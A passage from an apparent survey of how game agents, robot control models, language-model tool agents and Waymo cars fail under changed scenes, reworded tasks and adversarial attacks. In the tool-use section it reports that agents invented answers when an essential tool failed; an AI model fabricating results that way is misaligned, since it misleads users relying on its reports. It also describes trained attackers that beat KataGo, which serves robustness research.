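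From December 2022, KataGo's developers began a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The program learned to defeat the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the updated program:

- One won 65% of games against the version from December 2023, at 4,096 positions per move.
- Another used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% at 512 positions per move, but did worse when KataGo searched more.
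- After the developers had added positions from both attackers to the training, a further cyclic attacker won 56% against the version from May 2024, at 65,536 positions per move.

KataGo and an attacker also took turns training against each other for nine rounds. With enough tree search, the final KataGo program beat all the earlier attackers, usually in more than 95% of games. The last attacker, trained with about a quarter of the computing power used for the defended program, still won 42% of games when that program searched 65,536 positions per move. A separately trained attacker won 81% at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, so the training made some attacks harder.

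Changing the type of network did not solve the problem either. Convolutional networks, the usual type in Go programs, combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might make a large ring hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of games when the program searched 65,536 positions per move.

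These results count against the idea that a few added examples will teach the general lesson, but they do not rule out adversarial training on a larger scale. Defending against a fixed attack took little computing power, while finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training the defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of producing varied attacks could eventually make a Go program robust.

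### Training against misplaced objects

Adversarial training did better in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, serve the soup in a dish and deliver it. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, had one agent control both cooks. The counters normally start empty, but the researchers made up to three small changes to the starting state, such as putting an onion or a dish on a counter, or onions in a pot. The cooks could have made these changes themselves, so the altered starts are reachable.

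The attack estimates how much each change would lower the probability of the agent's usual actions, then combines the most disruptive changes. Failures were common among the permitted changes, and even random ones cut ordinary agents' scores by 74% to 96% across the six kitchens. Changes chosen by the attack cut them by 88% to 99%.

An agent that scores nothing in a changed kitchen gets no reward to learn from, so Wang and Liu first trained it to act in changed kitchens roughly as it did in the normal one. They then continued ordinary reinforcement learning with a mixture of normal, random and adversarial starts. The retrained agents kept 51% to 72% of their normal score under random changes and 28% to 53% under adversarial ones. This shows that much more reward was available in the changed kitchens than the original agents had earned. The agents' scores in the normal kitchens also rose.

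Varied starts seem to account for much of the benefit. Agents that trained on the same mixture without the first stage did better under attack than the retrained agents in two kitchens and nearly as well in two others. A defence designed for small numerical noise lowered normal scores and gave much less protection overall. The remaining losses are large, and the study did not include human players or real kitchens.

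### Testing in 2025 and 2026

Most of these results are for older systems. Lan and colleagues tested Go programs from 2022 or earlier, and the last KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. The attacks' success rates do not transfer to programs trained since then, which would need new tests.

These methods are still in use. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, describes MADRID, which searches for settings that expose weaknesses in game-playing agents. MADRID doesn't need to train an opponent, which was the most resource-intensive part of the Go defences. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) extends metamorphic testing to robots that follow written instructions.

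*Gimitest* (2026), a general tool for testing learned policies, includes metamorphic relations but treats satisfying them as necessary, not sufficient, for correctness. An agent can satisfy every relation in a test suite and still fail on a change the suite does not include. In the Go experiments, the retrained programs beat all the attackers used in their training, and their remaining weaknesses appeared only when researchers trained a new attacker.

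## Robot and language-model agents under rearranged scenes and reworded tasks

Researchers test robots and language-model agents with benchmarks more often than with worst-case searches. These benchmarks are fixed sets of altered tasks, and anyone can run an agent on them and count its successes. The score depends on which alterations the designers chose and in what proportions, but every agent is tested on the same set.

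### How these agents act

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that controls a robot. At each step it receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and outputs the robot's next movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations.

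A language-model agent acts by writing text. Its prompt gives the name, description and expected parameters of each available tool. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and a value for each parameter. A surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. If a user gives a phone number and asks where the place is, the agent might call one tool to find the place's name from the number and another to find its coordinates from the name.

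For both kinds of agent the instruction is part of the input, so an experimenter can edit the scene, the wording or both.

### Seven changes to a robot's task

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects such as bottles and bowls. Its four suites of ten tasks each cover different spatial arrangements, different objects, different goals and longer sequences of steps. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small for a person to notice. A high score therefore shows little more than what Witty and colleagues call repetition.

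*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the tasks in seven ways and tested ten VLAs. The table gives success rates for OpenVLA-OFT and π0, and the average drop across all ten models.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average loss, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 94% | – |
| Outside camera moved | 60% | 16% | 62 points |
| Arm starts in a new pose | 37% | 7% | 60 points |
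| Noise or blur in the images | 77% | 79% | 40 points |
| Objects added or moved | 77% | 70% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 86% | 80% | 30 points |
| Instruction reworded | 82% | 61% | 25 points |
| Background textures | 92% | 79% | 23 points |

Moving the camera preserves meaning, because the arm, the objects and the correct movements stay the same, but it was the most damaging change on average. OpenVLA-OFT did better than most models because it also receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist, which the experimenters did not move. A version without the wrist camera succeeded 95% of the time on the standard tasks and 17% after the outside camera moved. Fei and colleagues also blacked out the outside camera, and three models that still had a wrist camera succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

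A drop in success from a new starting pose is unlikely to mean that the task became harder, even though the arm has to make different movements. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a later model that succeeded 96% of the time from altered poses, compared with 98% on the standard tasks.

The layout changes included both adding distracting objects and moving the target object. Adding distracting objects barely affected five of the models, including π0, but moving the target caused large losses in performance. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the target usually is rather than what it is.

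Zhou and colleagues measured how success rates changed as an object was moved from its usual place. The rates for π0 and an older model, OpenVLA, fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units away. A stronger model, π0.5, still succeeded sometimes at up to about 0.4 units. Even when the object had moved only slightly, the arm tended to reach for the old position.

Zhou and colleagues attribute such failures to rote memorization of movements and scenes. The robots were probably using their camera images rather than replaying fixed sequences of movements, because success fell almost to zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera. As in Amidar, the robots may have learned which movement goes with each familiar image.

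### Whether the robot uses its instruction

Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by only 16 points, which could mean either that the model handles language well or that the instruction doesn't affect its actions. Fei and colleagues tested the second explanation by leaving the instruction blank. The robot succeeded about as often as before on the object suite, and its success fell significantly only on the longer tasks.

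Further tests changed the goal but not the scene, for example from fetching the alphabet soup to fetching the tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object. It may rely on the scene much as Atari agents rely on the opponent's paddle. If a scene always comes with the same instruction in training, the image alone determines the right movements, so the network can learn to imitate them without using the words.

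A good score on reworded instructions doesn't establish that a robot understands them, because a robot that ignores language will also pass whenever the scene alone indicates the task. Changing the goal exposes such a robot, since its old movements are now wrong. *RoboSeed* (2026), an evaluation that includes a newer vision-language-action model (VLA), reports a success rate of 84% on reworded instructions and warns that such results do not demonstrate an understanding of every variation in language.

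Zhou and colleagues also replaced the instruction with strings such as "xxx", and the robot picked up the salad dressing as usual. When they removed the salad dressing, the robot grasped at the air where the dressing normally stood. These results are harder to interpret than those with swapped goals, where the robot could have succeeded. Neither of these tasks has a right answer, and the demonstrations never included a case in which the robot should do nothing.

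*LIBERO-PRO* gives conflicting accounts of how rewording instructions affects performance. Its introduction describes severe sensitivity to slight paraphrases, but its results section describes apparent stability, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Its findings on combined tasks are clearer. The robot could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction combined the two tasks.

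### Newer robot models and more varied training

Robot developers in 2026 still use both benchmarks. LIBERO-Plus now contains 10,030 altered tasks at five levels of difficulty. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that a model trained only on standard LIBERO scored 69.2% overall, about the same as OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6%. The first model's success rate fell from 80% at the easiest level to 53% at the hardest.

Other recent models do better. The *RoboSeed* model, also trained only on the standard tasks, scored 96.8% on those tasks and 80.0% on the altered ones. On the object suite, it succeeded in all 500 standard attempts but only 83% of the altered tasks. The *ΔWAM* model reached 87.8%, though changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remained difficult.

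The improvement may come partly from better starting networks. *StarVLA-α* (2026) presents a deliberately simple model that outperformed earlier models on LIBERO-Plus after training only on standard LIBERO. The paper attributes this result to the vision-language network on which the model is built.

Developers can also train agents on varied demonstrations. LIBERO-Plus includes more than 20,000 successful ones for this purpose, according to *See What Matters* (2026). *Libra-VLA* (2026) tested the same model trained with and without varied demonstrations and found a small benefit. The score rose from 79.5% to 82.3%, eliminating about one in seven failures.

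OpenVLA-OFT seems to have gained more, but unevenly. *Kairos* (2026) lists it at 79.6%, ten points above its score without varied data, and the difference probably comes from training on such data. In this list, it succeeds 93% of the time with a moved camera, compared with 60% in the original tests, but only 30% of the time with a new starting pose, compared with 37% originally. The robot can use movements it already knows when the camera angle changes, but a new pose requires different movements, which may be harder to learn from the same number of demonstrations.

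Small differences between models' scores are weak evidence on some of these tests. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the official LIBERO-PRO procedure, in which each score comes from 200 attempts, so the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points if the true success rate is 50%. These results come from simulation, where the designers control everything that changes.

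### Tools with new names

Language-model agents have to cope with tools whose names and descriptions change. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training them. Supervised fine-tuning continues a language model's training on example responses, so it is a form of imitation. For reinforcement learning, they used a method called GRPO, which samples several attempts at the same question and rates attempt i by its reward rᵢ relative to the others:

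Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes attempts with a positive rating more likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, every difference from the average is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question.

Both agents started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. They learned to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools, some of which looked up phone numbers, coordinates and ticket prices. The researchers replaced names and phone numbers with random strings, and trained and tested the agents on different places, so the agents could not answer from memory.

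The table gives each agent's accuracy on 880 test questions at the end of training. The figure for tool changes is the average of three tests, each of which altered one tool.

| Change | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 91% |
| Parameters renamed | 82% | 92% |
| Tool name replaced with a synonym | 79% | 90% |
| Extra word or character in the tool name | 77% | 91% |
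| Tool name replaced with a random code | 65% | 86% |
| Old use of a familiar tool forbidden | 50% | 69% |
| Question reworded vaguely or informally | 78% | 75% |
| Question surrounded by irrelevant detail | 75% | 61% |

Renaming parameters did almost no harm, so the agents must have used the parameter names in the prompt. Renaming tools did more harm. When a tool's name became a code such as "Tool_a2fb", the agents could still identify the tool from its description, but accuracy fell by 17 points for the agent trained with supervised fine-tuning and by 5 points for the one trained with reinforcement learning.

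Editing a tool's description to rule out its old use changes the description's meaning. For example, according to its new description, the familiar tool for adult ticket prices calculated only a service fee, and a new tool gave the price, so the agents should have switched. Both agents lost accuracy, and the fine-tuned one called the old tool far more often.

Lv and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning forces the agent to read tool descriptions because it penalizes failed calls, whereas supervised fine-tuning lets the agent match tool names to situations. Their results for changes to the tools fit this account, but their results for changes to the question do not favour reinforcement learning. When irrelevant detail surrounded the question, the reinforcement-learning agent lost 30 points and the fine-tuned agent lost 7. An agent can evidently become more robust to changes in one part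 of its prompt but not in another.

They also claim that the fine-tuned agent becomes less robust as training continues, but their detailed figures do not show a steady decline. With random codes for names, it kept 74% of its normal accuracy after 200 training steps and 79% after 800. With a forbidden tool, it kept 53% and then 61%. The agent trained with reinforcement learning did keep less of its normal accuracy with a forbidden tool as training continued, falling from 89% after 40 steps to 75% after 280. But its normal accuracy rose so much over that period that its actual accuracy with a forbidden tool still improved, from 48% to 69%.

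Both agents failed under some changes. They often followed the old order of tool dependencies after it was reversed, although the descriptions stated the new one. Both also tended to invent an answer when an essential tool failed and no alternative existed. The fine-tuned agent ignored the error message, while the reinforcement-learning agent often acknowledged the failure before inventing an answer. Its reward may explain this, since declining to answer was never the best response to a question in training.

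### Varied examples for supervised fine-tuning

Lv and colleagues then altered 30% of the fine-tuning examples. Some had reworded tool names and documentation, some had unexpected feedback followed by a correction, and some had fatal errors followed by a refusal. After fine-tuning on this data, the agent lost 4% of its normal accuracy in the hardest test with a forbidden tool, down from 50%. It correctly declined to answer after a fatal error in 99.6% of cases, up from 0.2%.

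Each type of example mainly fixed the failures it resembled. Training with fatal errors alone raised the refusal rate to 99% but did little for renamed or forbidden tools. Training with unexpected feedback alone nearly eliminated the losses when a message redirected the agent to another tool, but the agent still almost never refused. Training did not include the specific test cases, but some tests used the same kinds of disturbance as the training examples, so the results are weaker evidence about unanticipated changes.

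Lin, Sang and colleagues had already argued in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) owes much of its poor reputation to unvaried examples. They were responding to Chu and colleagues' 2025 paper *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, whose title summarizes the opposing view.

The main test uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid and cannot pull them. The prompt explains the four moves, which are always called "up", "down", "left" and "right" during training. In the tests, the prompt names them with letters, digits or arbitrary symbols instead. The puzzles are no harder, and the prompt gives the meaning of each new name.

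Lin and colleagues also built a "fake" test in which the prompt gives the new names but the game accepts only the old ones. An agent can pass this test only by ignoring the new names in its prompt. The table gives success rates for agents based on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Usual names | Letters | Digits | Arbitrary symbols | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves alone | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
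| SFT on moves, varied names | 91% | 92% | 89% | 84% | 0% |
| SFT with written reasoning | 100% | 73% | 80% | 22% | 3% |
| SFT with reasoning and varied names | 100% | 97% | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 76% | 69% | 55% | 0% |

The agent in the top row scored zero with the new names because it kept writing the old ones, though the fake test shows that it could still solve the puzzles. Lin and colleagues attribute the error to the frozen prompt. The list of moves never changed in training, so the network could ignore it and attend only to the grid. The robots that fetched the soup when asked for the sauce may have learned to ignore their instructions in a similar way.

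Training seems to have weakened the language model's existing ability to use the move names given in the prompt. The agents mostly answered with those names early in fine-tuning, but did so less often as training went on. To counter this, Lin and colleagues named the moves in every training example with four randomly chosen words, so the agent had to read the list. The agent then handled letters, digits and symbols almost as well as the usual names.

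Written reasoning also helped with harder puzzles. On a larger grid with two boxes, the agent trained on moves alone solved 19% of puzzles, and the agent trained with both varied names and written reasoning solved 40%. The agent trained with varied names but no reasoning solved 9%, so learning to read the instructions did not make it better at planning.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is less convincing. The reinforcement-learning agents never trained on varied names, so the table compares methods trained on different data. In Sokoban, they also earned the full reward only for choosing the expert's move, even if another move was equally good. A second version, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solved only 43% of ordinary puzzles, so its poor results with new names are uninformative. The reasoning examples came from another model trained with reinforcement learning on these tasks,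 so the successful method depends on earlier reinforcement learning.

When training data was not varied, reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning on renamed moves in Lin and colleagues' Sokoban tests and on renamed tools in Lv and colleagues' tests. In both studies, adding varied examples removed most of supervised fine-tuning's disadvantage. It remains unclear which method would do better if both had the same varied data. Lin and colleagues tested only Sokoban and a card game, with two base models, and Lv and colleagues used one base model in one artificial environment.

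### The same game with new entities

Changing names can also affect agents with no special training on the task. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 474 games in which a model must discover something hidden, such as a number or the structure of a network. The model receives the rules, asks questions one at a time and then submits an answer.

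Fan and colleagues had language models retell each game in terms of health care, education, transport, manufacturing or law. In one example, the nodes of a graph became patients in a contact network. The underlying problem and its solution stayed the same. The table gives average success rates over five levels of difficulty.

| Model | Original game | Retold game | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 74.2% | 69.1% | 5.1 points |
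| Claude-4.5 | 73.6% | 71.3% | 2.4 points |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 65.5% | 58.6% | 6.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 47.0% | 2.2 points |
| Deepseek-3.2 | 45.5% | 44.0% | 1.5 points |
| Qwen3-max | 43.7% | 43.3% | 0.4 points |

These losses are far smaller than those of the robots, and some could be due to chance. With 474 games at a single difficulty level, the standard error of a score near 50% is more than two points, and GPT-5.4, Deepseek-3.2 and Qwen3-max did better on the retold games at some levels. The two Gemini models did worse on the retold games at every level, so their sensitivity is more likely to be real. But the models that wrote the retellings may sometimes have made the rules less clear, which could explain part of the loss.

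However, an average can hide instability. Suppose an agent wins 50 of 100 original games and 48 of the retold ones. It might have lost only two games that it had won before, or it might have lost 20 and won 18 that it had previously lost. In the second case, its results depend heavily on the story. Comparing the results game by game would distinguish the two cases.

Irrelevant text in the rules and replies hurt GPT-5.4 slightly more, lowering its success rate from 49% to 43%. The largest losses in the interactive tests came when the environment answered the model's second question wrongly and corrected the answer on the next turn. Gemini-3.1-pro's success rate fell from 74% to 58% of games under this change. Because the correction alters the model's evidence, it tests the ability to revise a belief as well as stability.

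### Success on unfamiliar games

The strongest evidence that agents can sometimes handle unfamiliar situations comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. As Rodionov explains in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), the agent must learn from experience what its actions do, how the game behaves and what the goal is. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people playing the game for the first time.

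Rodionov tested coding agents on the benchmark's 25 public games. One agent, built on the language model gpt-5.6-sol, completed every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. An agent that only repeated responses to familiar inputs would score close to zero on games it had never encountered.

However, the model is newer than the games, so its training data may have included them. ARC-AGI-3's designers also consider the public games an easier demonstration set and keep other games unpublished to test generalization. Rodionov did not test the agent on the unpublished games.

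Scores on new games restrict how unstable an agent can be, but only loosely unless they are very high. If an agent solves a share p of the original games and a share q of the altered versions, the share of its original successes that turn into failures is at most

(1 − q) / p

If both shares were 60%, up to about two-thirds of the agent's successes could disappear after a small change. If both were 99%, the limit would be about 1%. The calculation assumes that someone has tested the agent on the altered versions, and ARC-AGI-3 scores are not plain success rates because they also reflect efficiency. Stability alone does not make an agent useful, since an agent that fails every game is perfectly stable.

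The two kinds of test also make different demands. An agent in an unfamiliar game can treat everything as unknown and use its first moves to explore. A tool with a familiar name but a new description, or a soup can in an unusual place, resembles a situation the agent already has a response for, so the agent may use that response without checking that it still applies. A robot's network also stays fixed during a test, and the robot gets no trial period in which to detect that its camera has moved.

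Similar failures occurred in ARC-AGI-3. Rodionov cites an ARC Prize analysis of 160 records of play by gpt-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some agents applied ideas from a familiar game to a new one where they did not fit. Others completed an early level without learning a rule that worked on later levels. An experimenter could measure stability directly by letting an agent master one of these games, changing a single rule or object, and comparing its play before and after. Fan and colleagues found small losses, which is encouraging for language-model agents, but their retold games changed the description rather than the problem.

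## Driverless cars in unusual road scenes

Driverless cars face whatever happens to be on the road, whereas agents in benchmarks and simulators face changes that a designer chose. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must describe it in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, which publishes the report. For a driverless car, the recall is usually a software update that the company installs itself.

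Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed several of these reports. The software in its cars detects nearby objects, predicts how they will move and decides how to drive. Such systems combine trained networks with hand-written rules, so an error can come from either, or from how they interact. A recall covers every car with the faulty software, which is usually far more cars than made the error.

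### A pickup towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards through Phoenix, Arizona. The tow truck was driving straight along the center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right. A Waymo car came up behind the pickup in that lane and hit it with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, both were moving only a little faster than the pickup, and no one was injured.

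According to Waymo's account of the collisions in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the pickup was facing backwards, with its front wheels turned to one side. It stayed at an angle and off to the side of the vehicle towing it, rather than following in line as towed vehicles normally do. As a result, the software may have wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) states the wrong prediction as fact and calls the problem a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles.

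Neither document describes the wrong prediction. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing into line behind the tow truck and clear the lane. That would be a sensible prediction for almost any other towed vehicle.

The second collision makes Waymo's diagnosis more credible. By the time of the blog post, its cars had driven more than 10 million miles with no human driver. If such errors occurred at random, two would hardly ever involve the same pickup within minutes of each other, so something about the scene must have caused them.

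It is less certain which feature of the scene was responsible. In Amidar, the experimenters altered one feature and held the rest fixed. In Phoenix, the pickup faced backwards, sat at an angle, trailed off to one side and straddled two lanes, and the tow truck was also misusing its lane. Waymo blames the angle and the sideways offset. Replaying the scene in simulation with the pickup straightened would test this, but the recall report doesn't mention such a test.

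Waymo began installing new software on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and had updated all 444 affected cars by 12 January 2024. The report does not describe how the new software differs. It could better predict the motion of all oddly angled vehicles, or handle only this kind of tow. Go programs that trained on one attack still lost to variants of it, so a fix limited to this kind of tow might fail in similar scenes.

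### A police officer out of sight

On 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-news site's summary of Waymo's filing, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* gives a shorter version of this account.

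The order to stop was still in force, but the car's sensors could no longer detect the person who gave it, so the latent state differed from the observation. A human driver would remember the order and wait. The published accounts do not establish whether the software lost track of the order or recorded it but gave it too little weight.

The recall covered 4,488 vehicles. Waymo finished updating them on 6 November 2026, and says the new software responds better to people who direct traffic by hand.

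### Closed freeway lanes

Cones and closure signs are familiar objects that change what a car should do on a familiar road. In April 2026, Waymo cars six times drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the May incidents may have happened because its software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The report doesn't settle which, even though Waymo has access to the software's internal records. It is similarly unclear whether Atari agents that fail when the cars in *Freeway* stop don't recognize the changed scene or respond to it wrongly.

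Waymo's new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned road closures and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that enters a construction zone. All 3,871 affected cars had the update by 29 June.

The problem returned in November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The California Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. The department noted that the new incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide and filed another recall, again for 4,488 vehicles. AutoSpies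 counts 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision.

The department also cited a Waymo car that tried to pass a police "traffic break", in which patrol cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic. The motoring journalist Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway. This is only one driver's anecdote, but it illustrates how general knowledge, here about police cars, can make up for a lack of specific experience.

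### Gates, chains and school buses

Two other recalls fit the pattern less well. One followed 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024 in which Waymo cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers across their path, without causing any injuries. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected the barriers or responded to them, which covers almost any error the software could make. The sensors may also have missed some chains altogether because they are thin, in which case the software did not misinterpret them.

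People would probably have done better in at least some of these scenes. According to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*, NHTSA officials said that several of the incidents under investigation involved clearly visible objects that they would expect a competent driver to avoid. Waymo installed new software on all 1,212 affected cars between 7 November and 26 December 2024, and says the update made such collisions much less likely. The last of the 16 collisions happened during those weeks, and the report does not give that car's software version.

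Waymo's December 2025 recall involved an everyday scene, a stopped school bus. Drivers in the United States must usually stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for such buses, then set off again too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traces this to a feature that keeps its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, waiting cars sometimes drove on because the software treated them as being in the bus's way.

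The software had changed while the scene had not, the reverse of the Amidar experiment. The case is relevant mainly because the right response depends on a single feature, the stop arm. A car should get out of a bus's way when the bus driver wants to move, but not when the stop arm is out.

The August release may not be the whole explanation. Atlanta's school district counts six cases since May, three months before the release, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Waymo's report mentions an *increased* rate of such events, which suggests that some had happened earlier.

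Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over waiting for a school bus. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after the update was complete. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

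### Traffic lights without power

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the cars occasionally requested confirmation from remote staff before crossing. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

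The cars had a suitable rule for a single dark traffic signal. Asking staff for help was a sensible precaution, but it failed because many cars needed the same staff at once. Driverless cars generally stop when they are unsure (Fortune, 2025), which is a minor nuisance with one car but can block a street with many.

As the power cut continued, Waymo had its cars pull over and then returned them to their depots in groups. It did not publish how many cars were delayed. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company later began a fleet-wide update to give its cars more information about regional power cuts.

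### Unplanned scenes and identical cars

Nobody designed these scenes to make the software fail. Waymo's cars met the Phoenix pickup during ordinary driving, so a critic can't dismiss it as irrelevant to normal use, as they could the Amidar agent's failures in unreachable states. A test designer would also be unlikely to think of a pickup towed backwards with its wheels turned.

Human drivers differ, so a scene that confuses one may not confuse the next, but cars running the same software can repeat the same mistake. In Phoenix, the second Waymo car repeated the first one's mistake within minutes. Five cars drove past closure signs on 19 April 2026, and seven entered closed lanes on 18 May. An unusual scene that lasts for hours can therefore cause repeated errors, even if such scenes are very rare. Most simulator studies test one agent at a time, so they would not reveal these repeated errors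 or the competition for remote staff during the power cut.

Real roads also test repairs more severely than a fixed benchmark can. Waymo validated its school-bus update before installing it, but incidents continued.

### What incident reports leave out

A scene's error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of times the cars met that scene, but recall reports rarely give the second number. Waymo's two errors with the towed pickup in Phoenix would be a 100% failure rate if its cars had met a pickup towed that way only twice, but a 1% rate if they had met one 200 times. Successes in odd scenes usually go unreported, and the 7,000 dark signals are a rare exception.

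The count of errors is also incomplete. The first school-bus event that Waymo linked to the August release led to no citation, and the company found it only through its own monitoring. NHTSA thought other earlier incidents were likely, since the cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

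The reports also seldom let readers compare the cars with human drivers. Before the school-bus recall, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the recall report does not include the figures.

Outsiders usually cannot tell which part of the system failed, or whether that part was a trained network. After a Waymo car hit a utility pole in 2024, the company replaced both its software and its map, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). Waymo acknowledges in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that another car detected flood water on a fast road in April 2026 but only slowed down. The fault in that case lay somewhere in the car's response.

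Most of these explanations come from Waymo, which has the best data and a commercial interest in how the public sees its errors. After the power cut, a commentator at Stanford CIS, a research centre for internet law, urged the company to be much more forthcoming about its incidents. NHTSA's inquiry into the school-bus update may provide an outside check on one of Waymo's explanations. It is also unclear from one company's reports whether other operators' cars have the same weaknesses.

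These failures are consistent with Waymo's good overall safety record. The company claims 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and NPR mentions two independent analyses that support its claim to be safer. An average over millions of miles depends almost entirely on ordinary driving, so it would barely change even if a car failed every time it encountered a pickup like the one in Phoenix.

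## How saliency maps and generated what-if states fare when tested

Outsiders can rarely check Waymo's explanations of its cars' errors, but researchers with access to a trained network can look for causes. Two common tools are saliency maps (the heat maps mentioned earlier) and counterfactual states, which are altered inputs that would supposedly have made the agent act differently. Both imply predictions about how the agent responds to changed inputs, and researchers can test these predictions by making the changes.

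### Three ways to compute a saliency map

Suppose an experimenter alters one region of an image I to get a new image I′. The saliency of the region is the size of the resulting change in the network's output,

|f(I′) − f(I)|

where f might be the agent's score for each action or its value estimate. Atrey and colleagues tested three types of map, which differ in how they alter the image:

- *Gradient maps*, also called Jacobian maps, use calculus to find how quickly the output changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker.
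- *Blur maps*, also called perturbation maps, smear a small patch of the screen to remove the detail there.
- *Object maps* locate each object by matching it against a stored picture, then paint over it in the background colour.

All three bypass the game's state, so, like other pixel changes, they may produce an image that the game could never draw, such as a Breakout screen with a blurred ball.

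Object maps use images that come closest to real scenes. Painting over one enemy in Amidar produces roughly what a simulator would draw for a board with four enemies. But painting over the player produces an unrealistic scene, because the game always has a player.

Gradient maps are also limited to the effects of tiny input changes. A network's output might barely change when an enemy gets slightly dimmer, but change completely when the enemy disappears.

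### Forty-six claims, three of them tested

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and collected 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. The claims came from 11 of the papers. All 46 treated the salient regions as the agent's focus of attention, and 40 also proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

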